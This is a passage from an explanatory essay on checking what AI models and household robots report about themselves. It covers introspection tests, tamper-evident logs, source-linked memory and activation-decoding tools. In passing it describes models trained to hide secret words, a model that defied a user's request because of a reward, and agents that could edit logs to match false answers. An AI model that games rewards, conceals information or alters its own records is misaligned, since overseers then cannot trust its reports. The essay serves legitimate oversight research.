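By Martorell's definition, this causal dependence is enough for introspection. The definition doesn't require the model to outperform an outsider, who might also guess from reading a cheerful conversation that the "happy" direction was active. The match between the model's report and its internal activity doesn't establish that the model felt happy either. It relates two measurements, and the internal one takes its name from the examples Martorell used to find it.

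### Letting a model act on what it knows

Another approach avoids self-reports. Animal researchers can't ask a monkey whether it is sure of an answer, but they can let it skip questions and check whether it skips the ones it would get wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method to language models released in 2024 and 2025.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The team tries to get as many questions right as possible, so a model with access to its own uncertainty should pass the questions it finds hard to its teammate. Ackerman compared the model's choices with how well it had answered the same questions alone. A model could also hand over questions that merely look difficult, so the analysis controlled for features such as subject and length.

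Many of the models passed on questions they would have got wrong, but the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results was weak, at most 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. When Ackerman instead measured a model's uncertainty by the spread of its token probabilities, the highest correlation was almost 0.5.

A model could have access to its uncertainty and still score low. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman suggests that this tendency, which may come from training, could explain GPT-5's low score.

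The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model receives a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. Ackerman tells it that the answer was wrong, sometimes untruthfully, and asks for a different one. To comply, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models also change their answers for no particular reason, so Ackerman measured how often they did so when told only that their response had been lost:

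score = (c₁ − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here c₁ is the share of answers that change after the model is told it was wrong, and c₀ is the share that change after the neutral message. If these are 51% and 30%, the score is 0.21 / 0.70, or 30%. Some recent models did only modestly better than chance. Several of them seemed to use other strategies, but none of the alternatives Ackerman tested could explain the GPT models' success.

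### A robot's uncertainty and its mode

These results give some reason to expect that a robot's language model has usable information about its own uncertainty, but little reason to trust the statement "I'm fairly sure." The robot's choices may be more informative than its statements. A designer could let the robot either fetch an object or ask its owner for help, then check whether it asks more often about the objects it would have got wrong.

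The uncertainty must also belong to the language model. When a robot drove to a water fountain because a caption called it a "silver machine", the mistake came from the program that wrote the caption. That program may have been unsure, but the language model received only the words, so it could have been confident about what the caption meant and still led the robot to the wrong place. The captioning program's confidence can affect what the robot says only if software passes it on.

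Training might improve reports of uncertainty. Geiping trained models to answer questions about their own processing, such as how spread out their next-token probabilities were at a particular word. Software can measure this spread exactly, so the training can reward correct reports. But this kind of uncertainty differs from doubt about a fact. A model may be certain where the keys are and still be undecided about whether to write "sofa" or "couch".

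Reporting the robot's mode is closer to the task in the temperature experiments, because the battery charge and the camera's schedule are outside the language model. Better introspection would not help the model report a mode if its input contains no information about that mode.

Some energy-saving modes could change the model itself, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. This saves memory and power but slightly alters the activations, even when the text is the same. None of these experiments tested whether a model can notice such a change. Rounding errors probably resemble random patterns more than a concept like "dust", and the results with random patterns are discouraging. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials with random patterns, even though Lindsey made them much stronger than the usual ones, and the models that Zou and colleagues tested hardly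 located them.

A direct test would run a model on the same text at full and reduced precision, without telling it which was in use, and ask it to identify the mode. If its answers were no better than chance, a robot running on that model would have to get the mode from its software. If they were better than chance, the researchers would still have to check whether an outsider could identify the mode from the quality of the model's writing.

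## How a self-report can be checked

Checking a self-report requires comparing it with evidence that the language model did not write. The right evidence depends on the claim. The table lists four statements the household robot might make and the most direct check for each.

| Statement | Compare it with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I write less in this mode" | The robot's configuration | The software may not work as configured |
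| "Nobody came in" | A log that the agent can't edit | The sensors may have missed the visit |
| "My battery is low" | Telemetry from the same moment | The gauge may be faulty |
| "I wasn't sure which room you meant" | The model's activations, by altering or decoding them | The decoder may invent things |

Reading the configuration file is quick, but an engineer needs the version that was running that afternoon, because an update may have changed it since. The file also shows only what the software should have done. If it limits entries to one line in energy-saving mode, the engineer can look at the actual entries to see whether the limit worked. The robot and the person checking its battery report may rely on the same gauge. The meter in the charging dock is a better check because its reading can differ from the gauge's.

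If the robot reports "I stopped to save power", records can confirm the stop and the battery level, but to test the cause, someone has to change one thing and see what happens. The owner could charge the battery, put the chair back and send the robot down the same route. If it stops again at the chair, it didn't need a low battery to stop there. If the language model made the decision, an engineer could replay the moment with "80%" in the context instead of "14%". The engineer would need several runs with each figure because the model's answers vary.

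### A recorder that the agent can't edit

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal status, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. By then, the project had built and tested several recorders, including one for the e-puck robot and one for the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

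In the draft, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, which can't influence what the robot does. The recorder stores the commands sent to each motor and the position the motor reached. This would help with the jammed wheel, because a command to turn followed by an unchanged wheel angle suggests that something was holding the wheel. The recorder can also store the battery level, camera images, what the user said, what the robot replied, and a code for each decision, along with the reason for it. For example, the draft pairs a left turn with the reason "obstacle detected".

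That reason is useful evidence only if a rule-based program wrote it, since a reason written by a language model is another self-report. A recorder could also meet the draft standard without storing the battery level, motor readings or decisions.

Winfield and colleagues hope the recorder could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?" They note that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the rule that data flow only one way. Reading the log may improve an agent's answers. For checking self-reports, letting the agent edit the log is a much bigger problem than letting it read the log, because the agent could make the log agree with a wrong answer.

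The draft's protection against editing is weak. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code computed from the record's contents, which reveals accidental damage. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so a program that altered a record could easily compute a matching new one. A common remedy is to chain the records with a cryptographic function H:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Each code cᵢ depends on the current record and on the code before it, so changing one record changes every later code. A program with full access could still recompute the whole chain, so the robot has to send the latest code somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the owner's phone.

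Gaps in the record also need an explanation. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds, which is also how often the household robot looks at the door at its full rate. Every record has a date and time, so a five-minute gap between images would be obvious, but the reason for it would be unclear because the standard has no field for the recording mode. A manufacturer could have the software use one of the free fields to record each mode change, with the old and new intervals.

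The recorder can also lose all its records of the afternoon, because it overwrites the oldest ones when its storage is full. At the suggested rates it would write 17,280 records in eight hours. One of the draft's examples has room for only 400, and a recorder that size would start overwriting after about 11 minutes. A separate entry lists the number of records and the times of the oldest and newest. If the oldest is from four o'clock, the records can't show what happened at ten past two.

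Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. A robot that tidies a flat isn't automatically high-risk, and Article 12 doesn't set a recording rate, so the law doesn't guarantee that the owner will have a log showing who came to the door.

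### Summaries that lead back to their sources

Few owners will read 17,280 records, so most will still rely on a summary. They can check it if each statement cites the records it is based on. *BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot memory that works this way. It has a log where software can add entries but can't change old ones, a limited archive of original images and sound, and a set of summaries and facts that cite both.

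The system records when each fact was true, when the robot observed it and when the software saved it. It also gives each fact a status, such as observed, inferred, conflicting or stale. If the household robot used this system, "the robot stopped" and "the battery was at 14%" could both count as observed, but "the robot stopped because of the battery" should count as inferred. An owner who followed the links from that last statement would find the stop and the battery reading, but nothing showing that the battery caused the stop.

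The archive can't keep everything, so the software may crop an image, reduce its quality or delete it. The memory then lists the source as degraded or deleted. A robot could use this to tell its owner that it noted an obstacle at 2:10 but no longer has the picture, so the owner would know that nobody can check the note.

Liu and colleagues tested the links on 1,277 questions about videos recorded from a robot's point of view. The full system answered 48.08% correctly. When they removed the links between summaries of speech and the original words, accuracy fell to 38.61%. Without the step that compares descriptions of events with the images, accuracy was 42.31%. With this many questions, differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

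Even so, the full system got more than half of the questions wrong. The questions were about people and events in the videos, so the scores don't measure how often a robot describes itself correctly. Links make errors easier to find but don't prevent them. As the paper acknowledges, the model that checks an entry can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. If both mistake a water fountain for a drinks machine, the entry will link to a picture of the fountain, but someone has to look at the picture to find the error.

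### Forty trials of the journal sentence

An experiment can show whether the language model has any information about its recording mode. Logs and links can't show this. The experiment below and its results are invented.

An engineer sets the household robot's recording mode for 40 trials, 20 in energy-saving mode and 20 in full mode, in random order. The engineer doesn't tell the model the mode. In each trial, the engineer starts a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier answers, and asks whether the robot is keeping a simplified or a full journal. Half of the questions in each mode put "full" first, because a model may favour the option that comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes the same precaution when it asks whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use.

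The model says "simplified" in 18 of the 20 saving trials and 17 of the 20 full trials. Anyone who tests only the saving mode will conclude that it is right 90% of the time. In full mode, however, it is right only three times, which makes 21 out of 40 overall. Tossing a coin would get 20 on average. A better measure is how much the answers change with the mode:

d = P("simplified" | saving) − P("simplified" | full) = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

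A perfect reporter would score 1, and a model whose answers were unrelated to the mode would score about 0. With so few trials, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.25. A slight connection is therefore possible, but the sentence is close to useless for the owner. If both modes were equally likely beforehand, hearing "simplified" would raise the probability of saving mode from 50% to 51%.

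The engineer should also look at the probabilities behind the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about a model's activations. On one set of yes-or-no questions, it tended to answer "No" whatever the truth, and it got 50% right. But if one question whose correct answer was "Yes" and one whose correct answer was "No" had been picked at random, the tool would have given "Yes" a higher probability on the first question 83% of the time. The household robot's model might likewise have some information about its mode that doesn't show in the answers the owner hears.

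Three more versions of the experiment can help to explain the result. In one, the harness adds a line with the correct mode to the context. In another, the line gives the wrong mode. In the last, a second model reads the text from the original trials and answers for the robot. The invented results might look like this:

| Version | "Simplified" in saving mode | "Simplified" in full mode | Right overall |
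|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the mode | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 21 of 40 |
| Line with the correct mode | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 39 of 40 |
| Line with the wrong mode | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 40 |
| Second model, no information | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

These results would mean that the model can report its mode but normally has no information about it. The manufacturer could fix this by adding one line of text stating the mode, much as a counter let Waites's agent report its compaction. The answers would then depend entirely on that line, so a bug in the program that writes it could make the robot give its owner wrong answers. The second model also tends to answer "simplified", which suggests that the answer comes from what both models learned in training or from the text they share.

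If the model kept saying "simplified" even when given the correct line, adding status information wouldn't help, and the engineer should look for a standing instruction or a habit from training. If it gave the right mode despite the false line, it must have another source, perhaps timestamps, which a second model could also use. If the first model did much better than the second on the same text, it might have privileged access to its mode, or it might just be better at reading logs. The engineer would have to try several other models before concluding that it had privileged access.

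The most useful answer would point out the conflict, such as "I am set to full mode, but my entries are five minutes apart." The robot can't give that answer in this experiment because the question makes it choose between two words. The engineer should also ask some open questions.

A two-way question is also easy to get right by luck. A model that guesses at random will get 26 or more of 40 right about 4% of the time. Geiping uses questions about a model's internal state that are much harder to guess. Some models send each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, and software can record which ones. One of Geiping's questions is which expert ranked highest at a particular layer for a particular word. If there are 256 experts, all used equally often, a model that guesses at random would get two or more of 40 such questions right only about 1% of the time.

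Geiping also requires the report to change when the internal state changes, even if the visible text stays the same. Comparing the model's answers at full and reduced precision on the same text would test for this.

### Tools that turn activations into text

A robot's owner can't check a report like "I wasn't sure which room you meant" against a log entry. Researchers can test such a report by altering the model's activations and seeing whether the report changes, as Lindsey did by injecting concepts. They can also try to decode the activations into words and compare the result with what the model said.

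An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. They run the original model on some text, record its activations and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens, next to a question in ordinary language:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

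Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and v is the activation from the original model. The formula rescales v to the same size as h so that the oracle can handle activations from different layers.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the hidden instructions behind a conversation, such as the tone the assistant was supposed to take. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations.

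The researchers then tested the oracle on models that had learned secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. For models with a coded instruction, it identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The researchers also trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It got about 14% of the facts right for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

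These results are impressive for a tool that wasn't trained on activations from models with secrets, but they are too low for an owner to rely on. The oracle also doesn't indicate when its answers are unreliable, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't train it to express uncertainty.

Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question repeatedly. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted word. They also warn that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer may then contain only what a second model could have worked out by reading the conversation.

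An oracle can also fail to report information that is present in the activations it reads. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a model's activations made it worse at finding that model's secret word, though they had expected it to improve. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle found the word 94% of the time, one trained on a model with a different secret 71%, and one trained on the model itself 35%. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, so the failure occurred when it turned the information into an answer.

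The secret word was present throughout the oracle's training. If a robot manufacturer collected all its training data from robots in energy-saving mode, that mode would be present throughout too, and the resulting oracle might be worst at reporting it. Its failure to report the mode wouldn't be evidence that the mode is off until the oracle had passed a test on activations recorded with the mode on and with it off.

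A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the error

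|a − R(V(a))|²

where a is the activation, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. Before this, both models practise on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. By the end, the text lets the reconstructor recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The decoded text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network contribute to an answer, supported this. A log would have shown that the answer and the tool's output differed, but not where the 491 came from.

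But when the researchers checked the decoded texts' claims about what the model had been reading, they found false ones at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

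*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that training can reward a false text, because a text scores well if it lets the reconstructor pick out the right activation. The name of the Korean source may help the reconstructor do this because it points to the right subject.

In an experiment reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model used decoded text to choose between a true account of an activation and a rival account. When the rival described a different activation, the monitor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was a fluent account of the same activation with one to four false claims, the monitor was right only 56 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An owner who wants to know whether the robot was unsure about the room or about the object faces the second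 kind of choice.

Researchers are trying to reduce the false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training so that a text has to describe the range of activations it could fit instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of confabulation in three model families. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed several extensions. Some reduce false claims, and others let the tool use activations from several layers and positions. Longer training eventually worsened some results in their tests, which include detecting when a model has silently made something up.

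For now, these tools are better at suggesting what to test than at settling a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes use the same tool to run the test. In one case, a model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones, and the decoded text mentioned a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Random changes had less effect, so the text reflected something that influenced the answer. The same method could test a decoded text about which room the owner meant, if the manufacturer gives someone access to the activations.

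### What a check costs

A full log can use up the energy that the mode was meant to save. The camera and the models that process its images use most of that energy, while the text records are tiny. At the rates in the ethical black box draft, eight hours of battery and motor readings would take less than 5 megabytes. One image every 10 seconds, at the size in the draft's example, would take about 885 megabytes. The household robot's controller has to read the battery and motors anyway, so the robot can record them at the full rate in both modes. That would preserve the evidence of the jammed wheel even if the camera was mostly off.

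Source-linked summaries take more computation. Liu and colleagues estimate that their system needs about four model calls and 7.6 seconds of processing for every ten video frames. At about 300 batches per video, that comes to 38 minutes and four million tokens. They don't report the energy this takes, but a robot low on charge should save the raw records first and write the summaries once it is back on its dock.

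Even some less demanding measures would make the robot's statements much easier to judge. The figures below again assume that over eight hours the robot looks at the door 96 times in saving mode and 2,880 times in full mode.

| Measure | Extra cost over eight hours | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mode stamp | One line per change of mode | How often the robot was supposed to look |
| Count of gaps | A few numbers | How many of those looks failed |
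| Five minutes at the full rate every hour | 240 looks | An estimate of what the saving mode misses |

The mode stamp gives the most benefit for the effort required. It takes almost no work to add, and it lets an owner calculate from the sampling formula that a one-minute visitor had a one in five chance of appearing in the record. The program that controls the camera should write the stamp, and the harness should copy it into both the model's context and the log. If the two copies differ, an engineer can tell whether the model misreported its mode or received the wrong one.

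A stamp records only how often the robot planned to look, so the robot also needs to count the planned looks it missed. "I looked 96 times out of 96" and "I looked 61 times out of 96" are both consistent with a stamp of "every five minutes", but the second suggests a fault. The software should count a look only when an image has arrived, since a camera can accept a command and return nothing.

The short sample at the full rate is harder to justify. It would bring the total to 336 looks, still only 12% of the number in full mode. If each sample starts at a random time, the chance of catching a one-minute visit rises from 20% to about 28%. Spacing the same 336 looks evenly, one every 86 seconds, would raise it to 70%. Even spacing is a much better use of the battery for an owner who mainly wants to know whether anyone came.

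The sample is more useful for measuring how well the saving mode works. It can time a visit to within about ten seconds, and it gives the recogniser several chances to detect the same person, which shows how often the recogniser fails. But one day of sampling isn't enough, because if there were ten one-minute visits that day, the samples would miss all of them 36% of the time. The manufacturer would do better to sample for a few weeks on test robots and publish the results with the mode's settings.
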